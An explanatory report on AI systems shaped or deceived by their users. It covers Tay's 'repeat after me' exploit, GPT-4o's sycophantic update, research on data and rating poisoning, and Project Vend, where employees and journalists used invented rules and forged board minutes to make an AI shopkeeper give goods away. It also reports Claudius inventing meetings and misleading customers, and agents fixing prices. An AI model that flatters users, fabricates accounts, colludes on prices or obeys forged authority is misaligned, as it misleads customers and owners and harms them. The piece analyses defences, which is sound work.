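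The two sides still disagree about the cause. The plaintiffs say McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames his recklessness and denies any defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Both could be partly right, as the jury implied by dividing the fault.

### Tesla's safety figures

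Tesla's broader defence is that its cars crash less often with Autopilot than without it. For the first quarter of 2024, it reported one crash for every 7.63 million miles driven with Autopilot in use and one for every 955,000 miles driven without it. It put the average for all cars in the United States at one crash for every 670,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures would make driving with Autopilot about 11 times as safe as driving the average car.

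Much of that gap comes from counting different things. Tesla generally counts crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device. NHTSA calculates that only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag. If the national average covers all police-reported crashes, a like-for-like figure would be roughly one crash every 3.7 million miles:

670,000 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 3.7 million.

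The advantage shrinks from 11 times to about two. The true figure may be somewhat better for Tesla, because Tesla also counts crashes that set off only a seat-belt tensioner. But people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where cars crash less often per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average car. These differences could account for the remaining advantage.

Comparing Teslas with Autopilot on and off avoids the problem of definitions, but it does not account for differences in the roads they are driven on. A useful comparison would match the type of road, the weather and the age of the car, but Tesla has not published the data for one. Tesla also misses some crashes, because a car cannot report one if its antenna breaks or it has no mobile signal. In August 2025 NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had submitted months late, when the rules generally allowed one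 to five days. The published figures therefore cannot show whether Autopilot is more or less dangerous than ordinary driving.

The same dispute has moved to Full Self-Driving. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that cites a Reuters investigation and accuses Tesla of promoting the system with misleading and incomplete statistics. The letter adds that such claims may affect how drivers use the system. A driver who believes the car drives several times more safely than he does has a reason to stop supervising it.

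### More capable software, looser attention rules

In December 2025 Musk said that the latest version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Nearly every American state bans texting while driving, and Tesla still tells drivers to supervise. The case for looser rules is that constant alerts annoy careful drivers, and some of them switch the system off or look for ways to trick it. Drivers may also have to intervene less often as the software improves. But rarer mistakes are harder to watch for, and a driver who is texting has to look up, understand the scene and act in the time that remains. Tesla would have a better case if it accepted responsibility for the driving while drivers text, as the maker of a more automated system would have to.

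In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Full Self-Driving manoeuvres that break traffic laws. In March 2026 it upgraded another investigation of the system to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. The concerns include poor visibility and whether the system warns drivers adequately. If a recall follows, NHTSA could ask Tesla to publish crashes and miles driven for cars with and without the new software, which it did not get Tesla to do for Autopilot.

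## Systems that learn from their users: Tay and the April 2025 GPT-4o update

When a company trains a chatbot on its users' messages or ratings, some users' behaviour can change it for everyone else, whereas a Tesla driver who stops watching the road endangers the people near one car. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in March 2016 after hostile users got it to post abuse on Twitter. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered people. In that case, users had only clicked on answers they liked.

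### Sixteen hours of Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to talk like an American teenager, on 23 March 2016. Its engineers trained it on anonymised public data and on lines by professional comedians, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). They expected it to pick up more language from its conversations. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong* reports.

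Microsoft had some reason to be confident in Tay. Its Chinese chatbot Xiaoice had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident, though that was weak evidence of how people on Twitter would treat an American chatbot. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) says the company had also built in a lot of filtering and run user studies before the release. Tay did give safe, prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police.

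Users of 4chan, a message board known for organised trolling, started a thread about Tay that morning. For almost six hours they tried to provoke it, with little apparent effect. Then someone discovered that Tay would repeat whatever a user typed after "repeat after me", and another user posted instructions on the board within minutes. Tay was soon posting racist abuse and praise of Hitler.

Tay posted more than 96,000 times in about 16 hours, or roughly 100 times a minute, which was far too fast for staff to read the posts before they appeared. Microsoft deleted some of the worst posts and suspended the account. A week later, it accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" to its 200,000 followers several times a second. Microsoft took it down again and has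 made no public effort to bring it back.

### Did Tay learn the abuse or repeat it?

The usual account is that Tay learned abuse from its users. Harvard D3's *TayTweets with Trolls*, for example, describes a bot that used people's responses to refine its model of conversation. Others think most of the abuse came from the "repeat after me" function, which Microsoft should have found and removed in testing. The two explanations call for different remedies. A company can quickly delete a function, but if its bot is learning from trolls, it has to control what the bot learns from.

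The evidence for repetition is fairly strong. Many of the offensive posts directly followed a request to repeat something, and hours of ordinary provocation had achieved little before users found the repeat function. Microsoft's statements also fit this explanation, though neither named the function. A spokesperson blamed users who had abused Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, and the company's apology admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack".

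Repetition does not explain every post. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". It told another user that the Holocaust "was made up". IEEE Spectrum cites the Gervais answer as evidence that Tay had absorbed what the trolls taught it. But Tay's original training data probably contained plenty of text about Hitler and atheism, and a program that joins fragments of text could have produced the answer before any troll had spoken to it.

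Microsoft's logs could show whether Tay learned from the trolls. If it did, phrases they typed should appear later in its replies to people who had not asked for them. Microsoft does not appear to have published the logs, and many of the public screenshots leave out the message before Tay's reply. The public evidence shows that users made Tay repeat much of the worst material and that Tay also produced some offensive replies unprompted. Tay may have learned those replies from its attackers, but the evidence does not show that it did. That week, the developer of a smaller chatbot reported that a single abusive user had made it racist within a day or two, and that it still made occasional racist remarks months later.

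Whichever explanation is right, Microsoft could have predicted the abuse. Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online harassment, argued at the time that designers should ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. A tester who asked that question would probably have tried to make Tay repeat a slur.

Tay's successor, Zo, avoided politics and religion, and left the conversation if a user kept bringing them up. These restrictions made Zo safer but, like limiting a tutor to maths, also blocked harmless questions.

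### How users' approval entered ChatGPT's training

OpenAI periodically trains a new version of ChatGPT's model and releases it to everyone, rather than letting ChatGPT learn live from its conversations. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the default model, in about a year. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two post-mortems, explains the training process. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good answers. Then the model writes answers to many prompts, and a set of reward signals scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

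The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

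An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer has a quality of 0.8 but an approval of only 0.5, because it disappoints the user. A flattering answer has a quality of 0.6 and an approval of 0.9. The company gives approval a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and quality the remaining weight:

score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

The candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3*w*, so the flattering answer scores higher when *w* is greater than one third.

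Now suppose the weight starts at 0.2 and two teams each propose a change that would raise it by 0.1. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher (0.71 to 0.69), but with both, the flattering answer does (0.72 to 0.68). OpenAI gives a similar explanation for its update, which combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

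The switch to flattery also looks like an improvement to anyone who measures only approval. In the example, approval rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while quality falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so the worse model would score higher in a trial that counted thumbs-up clicks. Real training is more complicated because it shifts probabilities over a huge number of prompts, and the point at which the model switches to flattery differs from one question to the next.

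Besides lowering *w*, a company could measure approval later. If it asked the user after a month, when the business had failed, the candid answer might get 0.7 and the flattering one 0.5. The candid answer would then score higher at any value of *w*. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post-mortem, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help, but many users never return to rate old advice, and someone who has come to depend on praise may still be satisfied with it a month later.

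### The warning that OpenAI overruled

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good before release. Users who received it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with everyone else, seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

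Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the version that won the A/B test, known internally as HH, also made users more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, but OpenAI released it anyway.

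The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody recorded the concern in the formal review, in which case the review missed the most useful warning available.

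OpenAI now says that releasing the update was the wrong call. The testers were worried about something that none of the numbers measured, so good numbers were no reason to dismiss the worry. Testers' impressions are often mistaken, and a company that let every one block a release would release very little, but OpenAI could have delayed this update for a week or two and written a test. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022.

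### Withdrawal and repair

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, and users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which is more dangerous than flattery, especially for users with delusions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

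Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, a March update called GG, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI went back to it to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI told the public that the restored version had "more balanced" behaviour. It was probably more balanced than the April update, HH, but users could not tell how much sycophancy remained.

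OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. These changes address the failure well, particularly the rule on blocking releases. However, neither post-mortem gives a sycophancy score for HH, GG or the version before them, so outsiders cannot check how much sycophancy changed between versions.

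The best evidence of improvement comes from GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less validating and pushed back more on delusional thinking, and outside experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was safer. OpenAI built it as a new model, so the revised release process may explain only part of the difference. Some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Even if a company removes thumbs-up ratings from training, it can still reward flattery by choosing between finished models based on how often people come back.

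### Can a company train on ratings without sycophancy?

Researchers disagree about how fundamental the problem is. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is a structural result of asking people which of two answers is better. A rater must reduce many judgements to one choice, and agreement with the user is easy for the model to learn from those choices. The paper cites experiments in which raters preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates. It concludes that more ratings of this kind can never solve the problem.

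This argument is convincing for a model trained only on ratings. But OpenAI's main reward signal had apparently limited sycophancy before the April update, which suggests that a company can use ratings safely if other signals outweigh them. In the worked example, any weight on ratings below one third is harmless.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) is more cautious about the cause of sycophancy and more hopeful about correcting it. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's preferences. The paper notes that some kinds of sycophancy seem to increase after RLHF, but most of the evidence is observational and does not separate the possible causes. It proposes a correction that prevents training from making the model agree with users more than it did before, but otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have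 produced. Any sycophancy the model had before training would presumably remain.

A company also has to measure sycophancy before it can limit it. One simple test is to ask the model factual questions twice, once neutrally and once with the user's wrong opinion attached, and count how often it changes a right answer to a wrong one. This works less well for personal advice, where flattery may do the most harm, because the company has no correct answer to check against when a user asks whether to leave his job. For advice, the company could ask about the same quarrel from each person's side and check whether the model agrees with both.

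### How a few documents can poison a model

The people who rated ChatGPT were mostly honest, but an attacker can deliberately use the same route into the model, which is called data poisoning. The attacker may try to teach the model a falsehood or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Unlike a prompt injection in one conversation, successful poisoning affects everyone who uses the model.

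AI companies gather much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text to poison a model, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned) and planted a harmless backdoor that made a model produce gibberish.

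Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. It worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Some earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls 0.1 per cent, which for that model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length.

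A likely reason is that ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so however much clean text is in the training data, almost none of it contradicts the poisoned documents. If this is right, it should be much harder to train a model to state that Paris is in Spain, because millions of documents place it in France.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it should have refused, and it worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

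The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and in one experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models larger than 13 billion parameters or for more complicated behaviour. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to act first and the company can then inspect both the data and the finished model. The company benefits only if it carries out those inspections, and 250 poisoned documents are hard to find among many millions.

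### Poisoned ratings

An attacker who cannot get documents into the training data may still be able to rate answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single ordinary user, with only prompts and the rating buttons, can plant false claims in a model that later trains on the feedback. The researchers also made models more likely to write insecure code and to report false financial news. These results challenge OpenAI and others, who have treated ratings as fairly safe, partly because one person's ratings should be outweighed by everyone else's.

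The researchers got their most striking results from an easier version of the attack, in which they put poisoned examples directly into the training data. An ordinary user cannot do this. The model chose the planted falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 per cent of open ones. The researchers had poisoned a tenth of the 2,000 training examples. One user of a product with hundreds of millions of users could never supply a tenth of the ratings, although Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent, so a company that relied on such tests would not have noticed the attack.

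Other work suggests that attacks through ratings are harder. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker may need many poisoned preferences to mislead a model trained on a fixed set of preferences. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that a preference affects the model less directly and less predictably than a numerical reward does. An attacker who can only reverse existing ratings also cannot add new comparisons.

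These results may not conflict. Planting a claim about something obscure, which no other user rates, is probably much easier than changing how a model behaves in general. A company should therefore worry most about narrow subjects on which a few accounts supply nearly all the feedback, such as a small firm's shares or little-used software. It could wait to train on ratings about a subject until enough unrelated accounts have contributed.

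### Delay and source weighting

A simple defence is to delay learning. The company stores users' messages and ratings and trains on them only after staff have examined them. Staff might notice, for example, that 300 new accounts praised the same odd claim on one afternoon. If Tay did learn from its users during conversations, staff had no chance to examine the messages first. But delay only helps if staff check for the right problems. OpenAI trained GPT-4o in batches and had plenty of time to study its ratings, but it had no test for the fault they caused.

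A company can also give more weight to data from reliable sources. For example, it could count at most ten ratings a month from any account. A user who submits 300 ratings would then have no more influence than one who submits ten, unless he spreads them across several accounts. With web pages, a company might trust well-known sites more than anonymous ones, but well-known sites can be manipulated too. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text that models learn from Wikipedia, even though its volunteer editors remove a great deal of vandalism.

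### Finding the trolls

Six years after Tay, researchers at Meta tried to identify hostile contributors automatically. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a small program to label messages as safe or unsafe, using labels from simulated users. Some of these users were helpers, who labelled messages correctly, and others were trolls, who reversed 80 per cent of their labels. The hardest type, which the researchers called "gaslight trolls", submitted only subtly offensive messages and marked them all safe.

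Their filters compared each label with the prediction of a model that had not been trained on that label. One filter removed individual labels that disagreed with the prediction. Another removed all labels from users whose labels disagreed too often. A third did both, removing the worst users first and then the suspicious labels from those who remained.

| Filter | Error with helpers only | Error with half ordinary trolls | Error with half gaslight trolls |
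|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Removes suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Removes suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Removes both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the bad labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Judging users by their whole record helps against ordinary trolls, because people who troll once tend to do it again. The combined filter eliminated most of the damage, but only 54 per cent of the labels it removed were wrong. With real users, some of the correct labels it removed might come from people whose dialect or sense of what is offensive differs from the majority's.

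None of the filters Ju and colleagues tried reduced the error from gaslight trolls, and most made it worse. The training data had no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse, so the model could not learn that the trolls' labels were wrong. The researchers also assumed that half the users were trolls, which is extreme. In real conversations with Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, they found that about 13 per cent of users' messages were rude or inappropriate. A filter that used each person's other messages did better on these conversations too.

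The program in this study was tiny by today's standards and only sorted messages, so the percentages do not apply to modern chatbots. Newer work tries to make training tolerate bad ratings. For example, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes methods for when an attacker can reverse a limited number of preferences.

None of these filters would have prevented the GPT-4o failure, because the ratings came from sincere users. A filter that distrusts people who disagree with the majority could even have made the failure worse. If most users like flattery, that filter would remove the raters who mark flattery down.

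### Held-out tests and rollback

The remaining defences do not require the company to know which users are hostile. One is a held-out test, a set of questions that the company keeps out of training and asks each new version before release. It can catch a broad change such as sycophancy, whatever the cause, if somebody has thought to test for it. It is much less useful against a backdoor, because the testers do not know the trigger. Looking for a backdoor requires other methods, such as searching the training data for suspicious text or probing the finished model for hidden behaviour.

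Because tests will miss some faults, a company also needs to be able to restore an earlier version. OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update fairly quickly, but about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed a great many of them. It had extended the update from the first users to everyone in about a day, and most of the complaints came after that. If OpenAI had given the update to 1 per cent of users for a week and read their comments as well as counting their clicks, it might have found the problem after exposing far fewer people.

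Rollback also requires a good version to return to. Commercial pressure can affect which version a company chooses. OpenAI returned to GG rather than to older, less flattering versions, which were worse at maths and coding. A company can reduce this conflict by releasing personality changes separately from ability changes, so that it can undo one and keep the other. It also has to find and discard the ratings or documents that caused the fault, or the next version may learn the same thing from them.

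## An AI shopkeeper deceived by its customers: Project Vend

Customers can deceive an AI system without changing its training, and if the system sets prices or spends money, they can profit from the deception immediately. In spring 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Employees soon talked it into giving them discounts and free goods. Later that year, Wall Street Journal journalists used invented rules and forged documents to empty a similar shop.

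### A fridge, an iPad and a system prompt

The first report, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, came out in June 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, was Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to its system prompt, it owned the business, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, sent people to restock the fridge for an hourly fee.

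Claudius could search the web, talk to customers on the office messaging app Slack, and set any price at the checkout, including one below cost. It could also email wholesalers, but the emails went only to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius also had tools for keeping notes. Its information about the business on a given day therefore came from its instructions, some recent messages and its earlier notes.

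### Discounts, metal cubes and a loss of about $200

Anthropic published the result only as a chart, which runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder. TIME reports that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800. The steepest drop came after one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others joined in. Claudius ordered around 40 cubes and sold most of them at a loss, because it had quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

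Customers mostly got discounts by asking for them. Kevin Troy of Anthropic told TIME that Claudius often gave in to appeals to fairness, such as when a customer complained about not having a discount code that a colleague had. Each code Claudius gave out therefore gave other customers a reason to ask for one. Claudius also reduced prices it had already quoted and gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

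Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. With the discount, the shop lost money on any item it had marked up by less than a third. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius praised the point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Some of the lost profit had nothing to do with manipulation. A customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. That sale could have covered about two-fifths of the month's loss. For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

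Claudius handled dangerous requests much better. Anthropic reports that it refused when employees tried to order illegal goods and get instructions for making harmful substances. Safety training gives a model many examples of requests like these. A request for a discount is harmless in itself, and Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree.

Claudius could also mislead itself. At the end of March it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next day it claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place, and Claudius cited this meeting to explain the episode to employees.

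### A second model as chief executive

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report appeared in December 2025. Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had opened more machines in New York and London. The inventory system now showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and Claudius could collect payment before ordering anything. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to take part in every purchase. Anthropic added no new filters against manipulation.

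Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of this to a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. This is plausible, but the model, tools and instructions changed during the same months, and customers were getting tired of haggling. Without another shop for comparison, we cannot tell how much each change contributed.

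Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of the item. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Claudius and Cash ran on the same model, and Anthropic concedes that they shared many blind spots. Cash also made arithmetic mistakes. One of its messages gave revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and put the gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

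Employees moved on to other tricks. When Anthropic held a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted this without evidence. When it was then asked to change the name to "Big Mihir", it announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

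Proposals that sounded honest could also cause problems. An engineer proposed agreeing in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Both agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The agents would have missed this even with a better memory for prices and stricter rules on discounts.

### Forged minutes in the newsroom

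In mid-November 2025, the Wall Street Journal let Anthropic and Andon Labs install a vending machine in its newsroom. Joanna Stern's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes three weeks with it. The shop started with $1,000. The first version of Claudius ran on the old Sonnet 3.7, and Stern had to approve its purchases.

When only a few people were in the Slack channel, Claudius refused to stock a PlayStation, cigarettes or underwear. Its refusals weakened after the channel opened to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. Then Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, made up a company rule and told Claudius that it had broken the rule and must stop charging. Claudius set every price to zero. It also ordered a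 PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away.

The second version used Sonnet 4.5, had Seymour Cash as its manager and could place orders of up to $80 without approval. For a while it refused to cut prices. Long then produced a PDF describing the shop as a company whose purpose included fun for the staff, and minutes of a board meeting that had suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales.

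Claudius first told Cash that the minutes looked like an attempted fraud. Cash replied that Long must get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting. Both responses were sensible, but after the two agents discussed it further, Cash accepted the board's decision and everything was free again. The model could detect the forgery but did not keep acting on that conclusion as the conversation went on. The check Cash proposed was also weak, because one of the four colleagues was called Rob, presumably the Rob Barry who had invented the compliance rule.

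Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red during the first version, according to the article, though the headline refers to a loss of hundreds. The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which may account for part of the difference. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because so much text had built up. Logan Graham of Anthropic said this model had fewer guardrails than the ones customers use. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often a commercial product would fail, especially since the journalists were trying to break Claudius and risked nothing.

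### Bigger shops in 2026

Anthropic does not appear to have published a third phase, but it later ran a related experiment, *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees and agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company says it did not make the market especially adversarial, so we cannot tell from the results whether the agents had become harder to deceive.

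Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulated shop, includes dishonest suppliers. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, partly because it trusted suppliers too much, and it once paid a supplier that had gone out of business. But Opus also fixed prices with competing agents and sent them to expensive suppliers. An agent that bargains harder may lose less to fraudsters but still cause its owner legal trouble.

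In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco, run by an agent called Luna. Luna hires staff and deals with suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Ryan's *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* reports that Luna uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 and has a corporate card and a $100,000 budget, a hundred times what the newsroom's machine had. A café in Stockholm followed, where the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Staff caught this factual mistake because they could see the kitchen.

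### Instructions, claims and evidence in one stream of text

Long's forgery combined an instruction to stop charging, a claim that a board had met, and a document to support the claim. A human shop assistant could have considered each separately, for instance by phoning the owner to ask about the board meeting. Claudius received all three as text, in the same sequence as its system prompt, its notes and everyone else's messages.

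Companies mark which parts of the input come from the system prompt and which from the user, and they train models to give the system prompt priority. But this is a learned tendency that a long or cleverly written message can outweigh. The model also cannot independently check a claim unless someone gives it a tool for that. Slack may show that a message came from Long's account, but not whether Long has the authority to suspend the chief executive.

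People fall for false stories too, and fraudsters routinely talk retail staff into refunds for goods that were never sent back. But a human cashier would probably have called a manager long before the 140th message. A cashier's gullibility also affects only one branch, whereas copies of the same model are likely to share a weakness, so a trick that works in one shop can work in all of them.

Ordinary persuasion can gradually become prompt injection. A customer who pleads that a colleague got a better price is speaking as a customer, and the fault lies in the shopkeeper's response. Barry claimed authority he did not have, and Long did the same in a file. In both cases, the model treated a customer's text as if it came from someone in charge.

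The more dangerous form is indirect, in which the text arrives in a web page, email or file that the agent reads while doing a legitimate task for someone else. In the second phase, Claudius could browse suppliers' websites. A dishonest supplier could have put hidden instructions on its page for AI agents to choose its products, and neither Claudius's customers nor its owners would have seen them. The supplier would not have needed access to Slack, and the same page could have affected every agent that visited it. Anthropic reports no such attack on the shop.

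These tricks changed prices, orders and possibly notes, which the owner can inspect and correct. None of them altered the model itself, as poisoned training data can.

### A one-dollar car and a bereavement fare

Most companies' chatbots have fewer powers than Claudius, but they can still make promises. In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, tested the website chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. He instructed it to agree with whatever a customer said and to call its answers binding. When he then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe, a large SUV, the chatbot accepted. Bakke posted the exchange online. The dealer took the chatbot down and did not sell him the car.

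Jake Moffatt, an honest customer, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died in November 2022. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its reply linked to a page that correctly stated that the airline gave no such reductions after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada rejected his claim.

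In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, but the tribunal said that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

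Good faith matters because the claim depended on reasonable reliance. Bakke could hardly have believed that the dealer meant to sell a new SUV for a dollar, especially since he had told the chatbot what to answer. No court ruled on his "purchase", but a judge would very likely have seen it as a joke. A company can refuse to honour a promise that someone tricked its chatbot into making, provided it keeps the conversation as proof, but it should expect to pay when the chatbot misinforms a customer who asked an ordinary question.

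The two cases also need different remedies. Better resistance to manipulation would have spared the dealer some embarrassment. Nobody manipulated Air Canada's chatbot, but the airline could have had it display the approved policy instead of paraphrasing it. A general disclaimer would be a poor substitute, because it would protect the company from honest customers as well as pranksters. Claudius let down honest customers too. It told one Wall Street Journal employee that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and she searched for it there.

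### Limits in ordinary code

The strongest safeguards work even when a customer deceives the model. Ordinary software between the model and the checkout can reject any action that breaks a fixed rule. For example, if no item may sell below its recorded cost, the checkout will still charge customers even if the model announces that everything is free. This works only if the code has no serious faults and the model cannot change the rule or the recorded cost.

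| What people told Claudius | What Claudius did | A limit in code that could have contained it |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague had a better discount | Gave out more discounts | No sale below recorded cost |
| A company rule forbade charging | Set every price to zero | The same price floor, which only the owner can lift |
| A PlayStation would help with marketing | Bought one | A spending cap and a list of permitted products |
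| A board had suspended the chief executive | Made everything free | Powers tied to named accounts |
| A whole department had voted for one name | Accepted the result | A poll with one vote per account |

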